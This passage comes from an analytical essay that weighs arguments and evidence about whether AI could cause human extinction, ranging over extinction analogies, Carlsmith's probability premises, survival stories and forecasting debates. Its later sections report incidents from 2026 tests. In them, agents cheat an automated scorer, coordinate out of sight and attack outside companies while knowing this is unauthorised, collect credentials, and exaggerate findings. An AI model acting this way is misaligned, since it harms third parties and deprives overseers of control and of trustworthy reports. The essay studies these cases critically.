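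The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the premise of the comparison, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and needs observation and experiment to learn about the world. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He says his argument needs nothing more. His ranking seems right and is enough to call one player stronger, but predicting the winner also requires an estimate of how much stronger that player is at this particular game.

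Chess also shows how defeat differs from extinction, since a player can win while the opponent still has most of their pieces. If the stronger-player argument works, we can predict that an AI would get what it wanted. To predict that everyone would die, Soares also needs a claim about what the AI would want. He claims that if an AI doesn't care about us, and more computers would help it achieve its goals, it would by default transform the world into one we couldn't survive in.

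### The species that humans drove extinct

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, points to the species that humans have driven to extinction. This precedent has an advantage over chess because it involves actual extinctions that followed the arrival of a more capable competitor.

Richards and colleagues deny that intelligence was decisive. They describe three ways one species wipes out another: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the climate or habitat. Less intelligent species can also cause extinctions. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere, and many scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. But the example doesn't rule out that intelligence helps, and humans have wiped out far more species than any other single animal we know of.

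The circumstances of the extinctions matter more than their number. About nine in ten of the bird species that have died out since 1500 lived on islands. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, survived only around a few North Pacific islands when Europeans found it in 1741. Hunters had killed the last one by about 1768. Like the rats of Christmas Island, these animals had small populations and nowhere else to go, so they are poor comparisons for 8.3 billion people.

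The passenger pigeon is a much better example. Between 3 and 5 billion of these birds lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Hunters used railways and the telegraph to find their breeding colonies, while farmers cleared the forests. Most hunters moved on when too few birds remained to be worth the effort, but the pigeons kept declining, probably because they bred badly in small groups. The species therefore died out without anyone having to hunt down every bird. Humans could follow the same path only if the survivors had a similar weakness, and Rodriguez's work suggests that humans can recover from much smaller groups.

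Neanderthals are even closer to us. They made tools, lived from Spain to Siberia, and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread into Europe. But they were few, probably tens of thousands at most, and researchers still argue over how much competition, climate and bad luck contributed. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people alive today carry some of their DNA.

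Humans rarely intended to exterminate any of these species. This supports Soares's claim that an AI wouldn't need to be malicious to cause human extinction, and counts against RAND's claim that extinction requires intent. When people do try to exterminate an animal, their success depends heavily on where it lives. They have removed rats from hundreds of islands, including South Georgia, but not from any continent, and the species they removed from South Georgia is still one of the most common mammals on Earth.

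Evaluating Kokotajlo's precedent also requires counting the species that survived. Of roughly 6,000 mammal species, fewer than 100 have definitely died out since 1500, although many others are in danger. Chimpanzees are still here even though we are far more capable than they are. Large mammals fared much worse earlier, with most kinds disappearing between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. So a more capable competitor can be fatal, but most of the species that met one survived, at least for the first few centuries. An AI economy could take over land much faster than humans did. The case for extinction then depends on how much of the Earth it would use, which we can't infer from the number of extinct species.

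### Carlsmith's six premises

Some philosophers have tried to replace the missing mechanism with general premises. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about a philosophy paper, reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Together they imply only that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence, since neither premise includes an estimate of how common such goals would be.

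The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument concerns very capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

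| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
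| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave the premises yields about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Giving every premise 95% would yield 74%, and giving every premise 50% would yield less than 2%.

Carlsmith doesn't need to explain how an AI would kill people, because he argues only that humanity could permanently lose power. This makes his argument more complete than most others but less useful for a claim of extinction, which would need a seventh premise that the loss of power leads to everyone's death. If that happened in half of such cases, his original 5% estimate would become about 2.5% for extinction. He gives no probability for this step, and the stronger-player argument can't provide one because it concerns only who ends up in control.

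### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start instead from a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises is false. In two, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because scientific obstacles stop it or because people ban the research. In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity, either because its goals keep it from doing so or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

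If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each story comes true when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is

P(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

If each survival story has a 50% chance, the chance of doom is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that this approach reverses the usual reasoning, which assumes that humanity continues and then looks for ways it could end. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore too low if he forgets a route to catastrophe, while the estimate by Cappelen and colleagues is too high if they forget a route to survival.

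Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, thinks Cappelen and colleagues missed a story. There might be many superhuman AI systems, and those on our side might hold back the rest. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this as a fifth story, but warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that the safe ones might be weaker. Giving this story a 50% chance would halve the estimate.

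They also accept Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound on the chance of doom, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. An unlisted reason is always possible, but the list usually covers the main ones. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because we have long experience of why people miss parties and none of living alongside superintelligent AI. They also note that their taxonomy leaves out nuclear war between countries racing to build AI, so the upper bound covers only the kind of doom they set out to study.

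A claim of extinction must also rule out a survival story in which AI takes over and some people live. Vredenburgh raised a version in which people survive in lasting poverty. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if competition for resources led AI to reduce people to subsistence, it would probably also push them below it. That may hold while there are billions of people to feed. But AI would gain less as the population shrank. The last few thousand people would use almost nothing, and finding them might take a lot of resources. Competition would then kill them only if AI used up the places where they lived. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, notes that the argument covers the next few thousand years, which leaves plenty of time for that to happen but makes the argument a poor basis for a warning about this decade. Cappelen and colleagues also report Svarc's objection that an AI could seek power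 and still care modestly about our welfare. Even very little care would be enough for it to spare a small population.

### Are these forecasts only prophecies?

Vermeer has become more dismissive since his report. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that predictions of extinction from AI look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test. The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are guesses rather than facts, and that they vary so much because we are clueless.

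Some of that variation arises simply because the forecasts cover different events and periods. Véliz's examples include a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 and a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction by 2100. She also thinks the superforecasters behind the lower figure are probably closer to the truth, which she couldn't judge if we were entirely clueless. But even people who take the danger seriously share her doubts about the numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

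Vermeer's own study weakens his claim that the assumptions are untestable. Researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people, and anyone can see whether power stations and chip factories run without human staff. The untestable assumptions concern a later stage, when an AI with all four capabilities tries to kill the last survivors. A confident prediction that some people would survive also relies on untested assumptions about that stage.

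Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability has a similar answer. A flat prediction that everyone will be dead by the end of 2036 is easy to disprove, since it fails if anyone is alive the next day, but nobody could confirm it. Hubinger's 10% probability is much harder to disprove, because it implies a 90% chance that we survive. Compared with an estimate of zero risk, our survival would count against his with a likelihood ratio of just 0.9. The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is testable in principle, but only by building a superintelligence and seeing whether anyone survives. Even Narayanan and Kapoor grant, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, that concrete evidence may arrive too late.

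People who believe AI threatens human extinction can therefore reasonably refuse to wait for extinction as evidence, but they should still name earlier events that their argument predicts. Carlsmith's argument does this better than Soares's appeal to unimaginable methods. It predicts that AI systems will seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses control, although in a very fast takeover there might be little time between the damage and the loss of control.

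Xing wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences, as well as testable predictions, before governments legislate, and he calls the appeal to superintelligence "handwaving". He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He says that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. Larsen replies that an AI could trick people into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares imagines an autonomous laboratory that would need no people. Xing rightly notices that both replies describe how an AI might get past an obstacle without giving evidence that it could.

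His standard is appropriate for a claim that extinction is probable by a particular route. It is too strict for the claim that extinction is possible, because nobody can measure every step of an event that has never happened. It also doesn't fit Carlsmith's conclusion, which could be true even if no virus ever worked.

Khlaaf gives an example of the kind of obstacle Xing has in mind. Nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, so Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. The worm got past this barrier with a person's help, which is why RAND's list includes the ability to persuade or deceive people.

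## What do the AI harms seen so far show about extinction?

Nobody has established a complete causal chain from AI to extinction, but AI has already done harm that might be evidence for parts of one. Little of that harm has been fatal. McGee wrote in *Here Comes 'Death by AI'* (July 2026) that more than 3,000 people die in car crashes on a typical day, while an AI agent is exceedingly unlikely to kill anyone. He made exceptions for military uses of AI and for suicides that chatbot conversations may have made more likely.

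### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. Other families have brought similar cases.

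In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Around 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have told it how they felt. So a death after such a conversation isn't enough to show that the chatbot caused it. Evidence of that would have to come from transcripts or from comparing similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot.

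If chatbots did cause the deaths in these lawsuits, then a system can do fatal harm through words alone, and a company can offer it to hundreds of millions of people before fixing the problem. That is somewhat relevant to persuasion, one of the abilities RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to cause extinction. But the harm doesn't spread from person to person, and it can't reach people who never use a chatbot. Influencing a distressed teenager over several months is also very different from persuading engineers and officials to help destroy everyone, themselves included. We should expect deaths of this kind whether or not AI could ever cause extinction, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

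### AI in war and crime

The largest death tolls involving AI are probably in wars, though it is hard to say how many of the deaths AI caused. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants.

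According to a column in the Los Angeles Times, the US military relied on AI to pick out a primary school that it bombed at the start of the Iran war, killing as many as 180 people. The column doesn't establish that AI chose the school. It quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds and that humans always make the final decisions, but he was describing the military's general practice.

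If these reports are right, AI lets an army choose targets faster than people can check them. This is evidence about scaling, because a shortage of analysts used to limit how many targets an army could find. But people supplied the bombs and wanted the attacks, and they intended their own side to survive. Armies have always adopted technology that helps them find targets, so we would expect them to adopt AI even if it could never cause extinction. Autonomous weapons matter more because they would give software direct control over a physical means of killing. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) notes that militaries around the world are already creating them. Even with these weapons, causing extinction would still require finding the last survivors.

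Spies and criminals also use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to hack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The campaign is evidence that AI can carry out most of a long attack once a person has chosen the goal. But nobody died in the campaign, and states were hacking each other long before they had AI.

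In all these military and criminal cases, the AI did roughly what its users wanted. These are cases of misuse, and are no evidence of whether models stay within their instructions. The Breakthrough Journal essay calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website without being asked. But the two are easy to distinguish, because only the first model is doing what its user wanted.

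### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence about whether models stay within their instructions. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

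OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they got them. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve their scores.

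Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that uncovered all this.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, so the explanation of where the behaviour came from is OpenAI's own. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during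 a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of exercises that trained agents to work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* also traces the agents' teamwork to training. OpenAI deliberately trained them to work together because many agents can achieve more than one.

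The finding most relevant to extinction is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the power-seeking that Carlsmith's argument predicts.

An AI would have to keep itself running to outlast humanity, and in this respect the agents were much less like the systems in extinction scenarios. Some of them ran experiments that ended their own runs, to give the others information about the scorer. The attack faded on July 12, partly because many runs had ended by then, including those of its main coordinators. The agents also depended on a test that OpenAI was running on its own computers.

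The attack also doesn't show that any of the models could kill people on a large scale. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that capable AI systems will often exceed their instructions. She gives extinction a 2% chance if they do and no chance if they don't, so her overall estimate is 1%. If the attack was four times as likely if systems will often exceed their instructions as if they won't, the chance that they will rises from 50% to 80%, and her estimate for extinction rises to 1.6%. Further incidents of the same kind could bring her estimate close to 2% but never above it, because they don't change the chance of extinction if systems do often exceed their instructions.

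The factor of four may be too high. OpenAI had set impossible tasks, mistakenly rewarded cheating and reduced the safeguards, so some kind of break-in was fairly likely even if AI poses no risk of extinction. The cooperation among hundreds of agents was harder to foresee.

### Anthropic's cases and the British simulations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and announced that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the models with internet access. The models stole login details and uploaded malware. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one malicious package ran on 15 systems.

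A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of the test is following its instructions against the wrong target. We learn more from what the model does after discovering the mistake. Zvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal Anthropic model each identified its target as real, and that Opus 4.7 kept going while the internal model stopped. Two cases are too few to show which response is typical.

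Repeated trials are better for that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models in a full simulation so that the models couldn't reach any real organisation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests were off, so these rates don't apply to the public version. The newer model may exceed its instructions more often, or it may just be better at finishing attacks that both models start. Either way, the result is evidence against the view that more capable models will cause fewer incidents.

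### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks rogue agents escaping from cages is a misleading metaphor. The Los Angeles Times quotes her as writing that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Khlaaf agrees, saying in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. She also says OpenAI benefits from presenting its models as having intentions, because this makes them seem powerful and excuses the company.

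Mitchell and Khlaaf are right that OpenAI was responsible. But a badly built test explains only how the agents got onto the internet, not why hundreds of them attacked another company once there. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Mitchell's explanation will be more plausible if the incidents stop when companies isolate their tests properly, and less plausible if they continue.

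An agent doesn't need intentions to be dangerous. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich compared the agents to a runaway program that damages someone's files before they can stop it. He added that some old computer viruses are probably still on the internet. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) argues that AI systems hacking on their own, without malice, could be more destabilising than people using AI to hack, and that this doesn't require a major breakthrough. These comparisons make the incidents more worrying as security problems. But the old viruses have survived for years without killing anybody, which suggests that such problems usually aren't deadly.

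The Breakthrough Journal essay generalizes this comparison, arguing that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people acknowledge. It was written by two people who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. The essay points out that the agents often used methods that human hackers have used for decades. It also says that every high-profile incident involved models in settings explicitly designed to test their limits, like a prototype aircraft on a test flight, and that commentators have extrapolated far beyond those settings.

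The claim about settings isn't quite right. OpenAI's agents first contacted each other and reached the internet during training runs in May, weeks before the test in July. Engineers also take failures on test flights seriously because the same aircraft might fail with passengers on board. The comparison with human hackers is better, but only for the methods. Human hackers have never coordinated 700 tireless copies of a few individuals, so their record is a weak guide to how far such an attack could spread.

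The Breakthrough Journal article accepts that AI could contribute to a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but denies that extinction is the right standard for judging AI safety. It also finds it odd that RAND's researchers allow for an AI secretly taking over industry to heat the climate but not to build more nuclear warheads. This is a good objection, although fixing the inconsistency could make extinction more plausible by adding a route that RAND had ruled out.

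Soares takes the opposite view of the same incidents. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, he calls the attack "GPT's first felony" and says nobody has yet worked out how to make AI care about humanity. The attack supports that narrower point, since OpenAI failed to stop its agents from doing something many of them recognised as wrong.

Marcus writes that even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the annihilation of the species. He says he has never seen anyone who fears extinction from AI address that question with sophistication, and accuses them of knowing nothing about how war works. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus does expect AI to cost human lives and considers self-regulation inadequate. His objection is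 a strong one against using the 2026 break-ins as evidence of extinction, because they concern motive and control, and he is asking how an attempted takeover would end in extinction.

### A laboratory trial with novices

One way AI could cause mass death is by helping someone make a pathogen, and one experiment has measured how much it helps beginners with the practical work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. The investigators registered their plan in advance and didn't know who was in which group.

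| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the main test, shown in the top row, four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. The difference in growing cells fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people a little less likely to succeed or much more likely.

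The trial is more useful than a collection of alarming anecdotes because it had a comparison group and could have gone either way. A large benefit would have supported the claim that AI lets more people start an epidemic. The actual result is slightly more probable if AI poses no such danger, although someone who worries only about later models would have expected much the same result. We couldn't have learned from either outcome whether the epidemic would reach everyone. The trial didn't involve designing or releasing a new pathogen, and all the reasons epidemics leave survivors would still apply.

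### Do weaker systems set a ceiling?

A reassuring result from 2025 may be out of date, because AI has improved since. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Claude Mythos Preview, tested three years later, reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the latest OpenAI model 167.

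In his October 2026 letter, Alexander uses this history against Pinker. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Pinker guessed that larger models would not fix such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says there is no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular level, including just below human ability.

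He also answers the objection that AI is good at some things and bad at others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on very different tests. Models that are better at one task therefore tend to be better at most others. Alexander expects that if models keep improving, they will eventually beat people even at the tasks models do worst.

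His argument is a good reply to anyone who says AI will never kill many people because it has killed few so far. By the 1930s, radioactivity had killed dozens of women who had painted watch dials with radium, but that death toll set no limit on how many people a nuclear weapon could kill in 1945. The dial painters' deaths also gave no reason to expect the bomb. Physicists predicted it by working out how a chain reaction would release energy, a mechanism that had nothing to do with swallowing radium paint.

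Rising capability weakens both inferences from the record. If future systems will be very different from present ones, the small harms so far are no reassurance, and the break-ins are weak evidence of what those systems would do. Capability scores don't resolve this, because nobody knows what score on Epoch's index would show that an AI could run a power station without people or find survivors on a remote island. Tests closer to a particular danger are more useful. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. That is more worrying than Hong's trial, but it is the company's own assessment, concerns experts instead of beginners, and again bears on how a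 disaster would start.

### Can smaller harms add up to extinction?

The evidence looks different if extinction doesn't require one enormous attack. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms interact and weaken society over many years, until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Eventually, cyberattacks on power grids start a chain of crises that weakened governments can't handle.

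On this view, lawsuits over chatbots and break-ins at companies are more than precedents, because they might be early parts of the catastrophe itself. But harms add up only if people repair the damage too slowly. Suppose AI does 2 points of damage to society each year, collapse comes at 50 points, and people repair a fixed share of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at

damage = yearly harm ÷ share repaired

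If people repair 10% of the damage each year, it never rises above 20 points and society survives indefinitely. If they repair only 2%, the damage heads towards 100 points and passes 50 after about 35 years. The yearly harm is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a list of incidents which case we are in. We would need to know whether institutions are recovering more slowly than before, and whether one kind of harm makes another harder to repair. OpenAI rebuilt its systems after July and tightened its safeguards. This is a small example of repair, but not a very reassuring one, because the company acted only after its agents had attacked somebody else.

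Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in the collapse of civilisation, which she treats as an existential catastrophe. Even if the scenario is right, a collapse brought on by power failures and civil conflict would probably leave enough people to continue the species, for the reasons Rodriguez gives.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if no AI system breaks an instruction or hacks its way out of a test. In their account, governments and economies serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill all those roles more cheaply, leaders have less reason to care what people want, and those who still keep people in charge lose out to competitors. Companies that depend on AI can also press for laws that suit them, so as people lose influence over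 the economy, they find it harder to keep influence over the state.

The July attack is therefore almost irrelevant to Kulveit's argument. An officer who approves a machine's target in 20 seconds is better evidence, because he still has the authority to refuse but hardly uses it. Showing that people are permanently losing control would take many such examples, from across most of society. Each example would be fairly likely even if people weren't permanently losing control, since they hand routine decisions to machines all the time and sometimes take them back.

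Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, but people could survive it. States funded by oil revenue are a rough precedent, since rulers who don't need to tax their citizens often give them little say in government. Most of those states keep their citizens alive, and some pay them generous subsidies. But their rulers are human and have relatives and supporters among the population, while an economy run by AI might have no such ties to people.

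Disempowerment would lead to extinction only if people lost the land, water and energy they need to live and couldn't get them back. An AI economy that kept growing might eventually take them, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland. This is the most plausible way for gradual harms to end in extinction, because people who had already lost political and military power couldn't do much to prevent it. It would probably take much longer than Coxon's or Hubinger's warnings allow. Wages, land ownership and political influence would also have to shift away from people beforehand, and economists can already measure wages and land ownership.
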